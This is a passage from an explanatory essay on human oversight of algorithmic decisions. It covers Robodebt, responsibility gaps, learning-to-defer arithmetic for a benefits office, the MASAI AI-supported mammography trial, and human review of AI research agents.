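A promise of human judgment can help an algorithm gain acceptance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score whose workings the company kept secret, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that judges received a written warning about its limits. If judges can't correct for those limits, these conditions do more to keep the score in use than to protect the defendant.

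Evidence that people often miss errors has grown since Green wrote, but he was also concerned with discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals' pay could depend on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

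About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

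Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. Yet the biased AI still influenced them enough to reverse their preference between men and women, even though they had received a warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as without one, so there's no sign that the AI gave people new opportunities to act on them. Participants were also paid to pick good performers, not asked to prevent discrimination, and some said in later interviews they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment therefore shows that having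 a professional in the loop wasn't enough, but leaves open whether an overseer with training and a clear duty to correct bias would do better.

Green's critics can build on that last point. People do sometimes intervene successfully, and The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took control when their autonomous car was heading into danger. The Uber reviewers failed partly because they lacked information and authority, and a company can supply both. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, proposes checking whether users can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether they can exercise their right to override it in practice. Without these checks, Spatola warns, review may become "procedural theater".

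This position is closer to Green's than it looks, since both require tests. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. The two positions differ over what an agency should do if it has no results. Green is surely right that it should wait, at least when the program can stop somebody's income.

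His claim about legitimacy is harder to prove than his claim about people's abilities. We'd need to know which algorithms governments would have abandoned if they could not have promised oversight, and they might have used some of them anyway, with no person involved. His evidence also mainly concerns people correcting a program's output. It isn't evidence against having an officer hear the claimant, which she can do well even if she is poor at spotting a faulty score.

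### Many hands and missing culprits

If the office wrongly refuses a claim because the program read a missing wage as zero, the causes include the tax authority's new file format, a developer's line of code, a manager's time limit for each file and an officer's signature. Each person involved can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson used the term *the problem of many hands* for the difficulty of saying, even in principle, who is morally responsible for a government's decisions when many officials contribute to them.

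The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if she could have known how it would behave and had some control over it. But the developers of a learning system don't write the rules it ends up using, and they may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that in some cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, whereas with many hands, several people may each deserve some blame.

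The benefits program learned its rules from old files, and its developers can't say in advance how it will score a given claimant. But they can measure its error rate, which is about 150 in every 1,000 claims. A manager who knows this figure and still lets the program stop payments has chosen to impose those errors on people, and she can answer for that choice without having foreseen any particular error. If she never asked for the figure, she can answer for that failure. A gap in responsibility would remain only if the program failed in a way that careful testing could not have revealed. Even then, the office could compensate the claimant, because a duty to pay for harm need not depend on anyone being to blame.

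Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her comparison with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails, a person may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

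One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented stalls. One pilot pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and the crew did not recover it in the four and a half minutes before it hit the water.

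Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious errors. Elish argues that these accounts paid too little attention to how the automation had shaped the pilots' task. It flew the plane nearly all the time, so they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and then it returned control to them in a confusing emergency. She doesn't claim that they were blameless, but an investigator who stopped at their mistakes would have missed things that the manufacturer and the airline could change.

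To avoid creating a crumple zone in the benefits office, managers could assign duties to each role in advance, and give each person only duties she has the means to perform. The developers would test what the program does with missing data. The manager would watch for sudden changes in the number of refusals, which an officer can't see from her own cases. The officer would compare the wage record with any payslip in the file, and would need enough time to do so. The head of the office would answer to claimants and pay compensation, whoever had made the mistake. The AI Act follows the same idea by giving suppliers and users separate duties. The weakness of this approach is that a fault may be covered by nobody's duties, so somebody has to be responsible for the list of duties itself.

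### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates a decision without keeping human checks or an effective appeal. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments that it said people should not have received. The scheme relied on a calculation that anyone could do by hand, not on machine learning.

The tax office had records of people's annual earnings, while Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculated what it owed them from their fortnightly income. When the two sets of records disagreed and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the program divided the annual figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

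Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual income was A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 each fortnight she was on benefits. If each dollar of earnings reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the program would calculate a debt of A$6,500, although she owed nothing. The method works for people with steady earnings all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits rarely have them.

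Staff had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they had usually looked for better evidence first. The fully automated version, which began in 2016, removed most of that work:

| Step | Earlier practice | Automated scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting cases | Staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year | The system started up to 20,000 a week |
| Finding out fortnightly earnings | Staff could ask the employer for payslips | The recipient had to find them, sometimes from years earlier |
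| When evidence was missing | An officer considered what to do next | The program averaged the annual income |
| Raising the debt | An officer worked it out | The program worked it out and issued the notice |

The change also reversed the burden of proof. Centrelink had previously needed evidence that a person owed money, but now the person had to prove that they did not. Some people never received the first letter because it went to an old address, and learned of the debt only when a collection agency contacted them.

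People could appeal their debts and win. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, but it did not apply them to everyone else either. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. Staff also noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about them in 2017, but she had no power to stop them.

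Debts based solely on averaging had been unlawful from the start, but the government conceded this only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case about a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the same court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

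A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law, but that the proposal put to ministers left out the problem. She found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the proposal. Morrison rejected that finding.

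This was a problem of many hands, but there was no responsibility gap, because the calculation was entirely predictable and officials had received advice that it was unlawful. Holmes traced what particular ministers, officials and lawyers had known and done, and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

Putting an officer back at the end of the process to approve each averaged debt with a click would have left the debts just as unlawful, and the officer might have been blamed for them. Recipients needed someone to obtain the payslips before Centrelink claimed any money, and someone senior to act on the first successful appeal. Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to seek review, explanations in plain language and rules that independent experts could inspect. She also proposed a body to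 monitor and audit such systems. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the scheme's victims a further A$475 million, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million.

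## How can work be divided between people and algorithms?

An office can divide work between its staff and a program in several ways. It could let the program decide some claims and give the rest to officers. It could use the program's score to set how many people examine a claim. It could also split each claim into parts, so that the program picks out facts and an officer makes the decision. By contrast, having an officer approve each Robodebt notice with a click would have achieved little.

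### Sending some claims to an officer

*Deferral* is a rule for handing certain cases from the program to a person. In the oldest version, the program hands over a case whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule ignores who receives the case. If the program is right about 60% of claims involving a foreign pension and officers are right about only 55%, the office makes more errors by handing them over, however low the program's confidence is.

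*Learning to defer* compares the program with the person. Madras and colleagues set up the problem in this form in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out more of the theory. If every error costs the same, the office should hand case *x* to the officer when

P(officer is right | *x*) > P(program is right | *x*).

Suppose the office's 1,000 claims are of three types:

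| Type of claim | Number | Program right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 500 | 95% (475 claims) | 80% (400 claims) |
| Several employers | 300 | 85% (255 claims) | 75% (225 claims) |
| Self-employed | 200 | 60% (120 claims) | 77.5% (155 claims) |

The program alone gets 850 claims right, and the officer alone gets 780. If the office sends her only the self-employed claims, together they get 475 + 255 + 155 = 885 right, and she reads 200 files instead of 1,000.

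The best division of claims depends on how much better she is than the program at each kind. She is a little better at claims with one employer than at self-employed ones, but if the office sent her the claims she is best at, the total would be 400 + 255 + 120 = 775, which is worse than either she or the program could do alone.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a cost of consulting the expert. The officer's error rate on self-employed claims is 17.5 percentage points lower than the program's. If the office values her time on one file at a tenth of the cost of an error, it should still send her these claims, but if it values her time at a fifth of that cost, it should leave them to the program.

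Some errors may be worse than others. On the self-employed claims, the officer makes 45 errors and the program makes 80. Suppose all of hers are investigations of honest people, all of the program's are payments to fraudsters, and the office considers wrongful investigations twice as bad. Her errors then count as 90 against the program's 80, and the office should leave these claims to the program.

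The program has to learn when to defer from old files that record the data, the officer's decision and the true outcome. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "pay" and "investigate". For each file, the program divides 100% among the three answers and incurs a penalty of

−log(share for the true answer) − *R* × log(share for "defer"),

where *R* is 1 if the officer was right about that file and 0 if she was wrong. The program therefore gains from putting weight on "defer" only where officers tend to be right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the average penalty leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

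If the program's only information is that a claimant is self-employed, the shares settle at 33.8% for the likelier answer, 22.5% for the other and 43.7% for "defer". These are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.775, each divided by 1.775. "Defer" has the largest share, so the officer gets the claim. For a claim with one employer, the shares in the same order are 52.8%, 2.8% and 44.4%, so the program decides.

A simpler method is to build the most accurate program, estimate how often officers are right, and then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag object that a program built this way cannot specialise. Suppose a missing wage record often points to fraud among employees but means nothing among the self-employed, who have no employer to file one. A simple program that gives the missing record the same weight for everybody will give it too little weight for employees and too much for the self-employed. If officers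 take all the self-employed claims, the developers can fit the weight to employees alone. The gain should be largest when data are scarce or the program is simple, since a more flexible program with enough data could learn both patterns.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, but they simulated the experts who read the X-rays. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) extended the approach so that the system also chooses what information the expert receives and accounts for the cost of obtaining it. In the benefits office, such a system might send one self-employed person's claim to an officer as it stands and order a bank check for another.

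### When the rule stops working

The office's figures describe past claims. Suppose the tax authority changes its file format and the program's accuracy on claims with one employer falls from 95% to 75%. The total number of correct decisions then drops from 885 to 785. The officer would now be better at these claims, but she no longer sees them, so she can't notice the fault. The office could guard against this by fully investigating a random 25 of these 500 claims. It would expect to find about six errors, compared with about one before the change. The program also needs such a sample to learn when to defer.

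The office may also have too few officers. If they can read only half of the self-employed claims, the gain over the program alone falls from 35 correct decisions to about 17. When several types of claim would benefit from an officer, the office should compare the gain per hour. If a self-employed claim takes six minutes, an hour of an officer's time yields 10 × 0.175, or 1.75 more correct decisions. If another type takes two minutes and the officer is only 10 percentage points more accurate than the program, an hour yields 30 × 0.10, or 3 more. Guo and Spiess (2026) report in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that Tan and colleagues have derived an exact rule for calling in a human reviewer on a limited budget and applied it to AI-assisted peer review.

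The officer's 77.5% accuracy comes from reading claims of every kind, and it may change once she sees only hard cases. A full day of difficult files may tire her, and she may forget what an ordinary claim looks like. On the other hand, she may become a specialist, and people search more thoroughly when what they are looking for is common. She may also learn that the program sends her whatever it can't settle, and start to read every file more suspiciously. Deferral helps as long as she stays above 60% on these claims. At 70%, the total is 870.

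Deferral also leaves 800 claimants without a human decision. The office could let the program pay claims by itself but send an officer any case, whatever its type, in which a claimant could lose rent money over a disputed fact, so that the claimant gets a hearing.

### One radiologist or two

A hospital can divide work by stage, so that a person sees every case but the algorithm affects how much attention each case gets. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need a second reader.

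*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,934 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10 (7.2% of the total), and one radiologist read each of the rest.

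Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. The researchers asked them to read each scan before revealing the software's marks on suspicious areas, but showed them the score from the start, hoping to create a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer was rare among women with low scores might lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in that group, and they might miss fewer cancers among women with high scores.

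*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up. *Interval cancers* are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, interval cancers included, that screening found, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

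| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The trial was meant to show that AI did not increase them by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded, with an interval for the ratio of 0.65 to 1.18. It did not show a reduction, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

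Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may make treatment easier. But some might never have caused harm, and detecting those also raises the measured sensitivity. Reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were invasive, and screening with AI did not find more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that would have added most to this concern. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

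MASAI also can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Sending most scans to a single reader clearly accounts for the reduction in readings. The extra cancers detected may be due to the scores, the marks or both. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to the software or how radiologists used it.

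The radiologists used their own judgment rather than just following the software. It flagged 655 scans as extra high risk, and the researchers had told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 could have increased false alarms by half. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists. That seems sensible, but to judge those 400 decisions, we would need to know how many of the women later developed cancer.

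The radiologists may have become better at using the AI. The increase in cancers found rose from about 20% in an analysis of the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned from the follow-up tests on women they had recalled. If so, they had the outcome feedback that most laboratory experiments lack. The rise could also be due to chance. The trial involved only 16 radiologists and one brand of software, so other hospitals may not get the same results.

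Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University. They will have to watch for software updates, which may change what a score of 10 means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of one model gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. After such an update, the same rule may send different women to a second reader.

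### Choosing the facts or the options

Giving a person and a program different parts of a decision might avoid the disagreements that can arise when each makes the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that creative tasks had better results in their meta-analysis partly because such tasks divide more naturally.

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework for dividing work between people and AI, based on any team's need to reason, remember and direct its attention. AI can retrieve past decisions quickly, for example, but it may present outdated or invented information as reliable, so people should check the sources. AI can scan data without tiring, while people deal with unusual cases. People also decide how the work is divided and who may overrule whom. In lending, Gonzalez and colleagues would have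 AI analyse the data and score the risk, and have loan officers decide borderline cases and tell applicants the result.

The lending example has the same flaw as the oldest deferral rule, because an officer does not necessarily judge an application better when it is borderline for the program. The framework also lists noticing anomalies as a human strength, yet most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that their AI had become unreliable. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes. An office could use their framework as a checklist of tasks to assign, but would need its own measurements to decide who should do each one.

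Guo and Spiess study a narrower division of labour, in which an algorithm reads the whole file and highlights a few facts without recommending a decision. A person who has time to read only those facts then decides. She can check them and combine them with what she knows privately. The highlighted facts are always in the file, whereas a language model's summary may include invented ones, but a poor selection can still mislead her.

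Much depends on how the person interprets what the algorithm leaves out. Suppose 10% of claims contain a wage record that conflicts with the claimant's account, and the program always highlights such records. An officer opens a claim and sees no highlighted wage record. Guo and Spiess would call her *sophisticated* if she knows how the program selects facts and infers that there is no conflict, and *naive* if she considers only the facts in front of her and still assumes a 10% chance of conflict.

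Guo and Spiess recommend designing highlights for naive readers, since sophisticated readers will do at least as well with the same highlights. A sophisticated officer gets more out of each highlight, but the best scheme for her can amount to a code, in which highlighting an address, say, signals something about the wages. Guo and Spiess prove that such a scheme can perform arbitrarily badly with naive readers, who don't know the code, and that finding the best one is computationally intractable in general.

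They tried this on data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Highlighting up to ten features chosen separately for each home cut the readers' error by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also worked better than showing all 43 features other than the price. The algorithm in the model has the full case, so it can leave out a fact that would mislead the reader more than it helped. But the readers were mathematical simulations with accurate beliefs about the housing market. And a benefits program doesn't have the full case, because its data don't show whether the claimant is lying.

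An algorithm can also draw up a shortlist for a person to choose from. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of a driver with three possible routes. The first is best for her and the third is worst, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. A navigation program that ranked the routes correctly for her would offer the first two, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time. A program that wrongly ranked the third above the second would offer the first and the third, and she would always choose correctly because the route she mistakes for the best would not be on the list.

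The same shortlist would harm Bob because it excludes the second route, which is best for him. Song and colleagues ask when one program can make every user better off than they would be alone. They find that sometimes only a program with some randomness can do this, although maximizing users' total benefit never requires randomness.

In the benefits office, a program might propose three of ten possible next steps, such as phoning the employer or asking for a bank statement. Suppose an officer working alone picks the best step for 80% of claims. If the shortlist includes the best step for 95% of claims, and she picks it 90% of the time when it is there, she is right for 85.5% of claims. But if the shortlist includes it for only 85% of claims, she is right for 76.5% and would do better without the program. She may be slow to notice this, because the program doesn't show her the steps it leaves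 out.

### What people still do in AI research

AI companies are dividing their own research between people and AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

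People still often intervene in the work of AI agents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents spent most of their time on coding, running evaluations, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring experiments, and little on high-level planning.

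These figures are self-reported, and the one on interventions is hard to interpret. Rescuing a failing experiment takes far more judgment than answering a quick question, but either might count as one intervention. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those where somebody intervened and the agent still failed. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but they also had much more computing power, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to agents.

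Supervision takes time, which can limit what a company gains from faster agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. If a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review, an agent that writes it in one hour cuts the total from ten hours to three. Even if the agent wrote it instantly, the total would still be two hours. Reviewers could save more time by skimming, but they would catch fewer errors.
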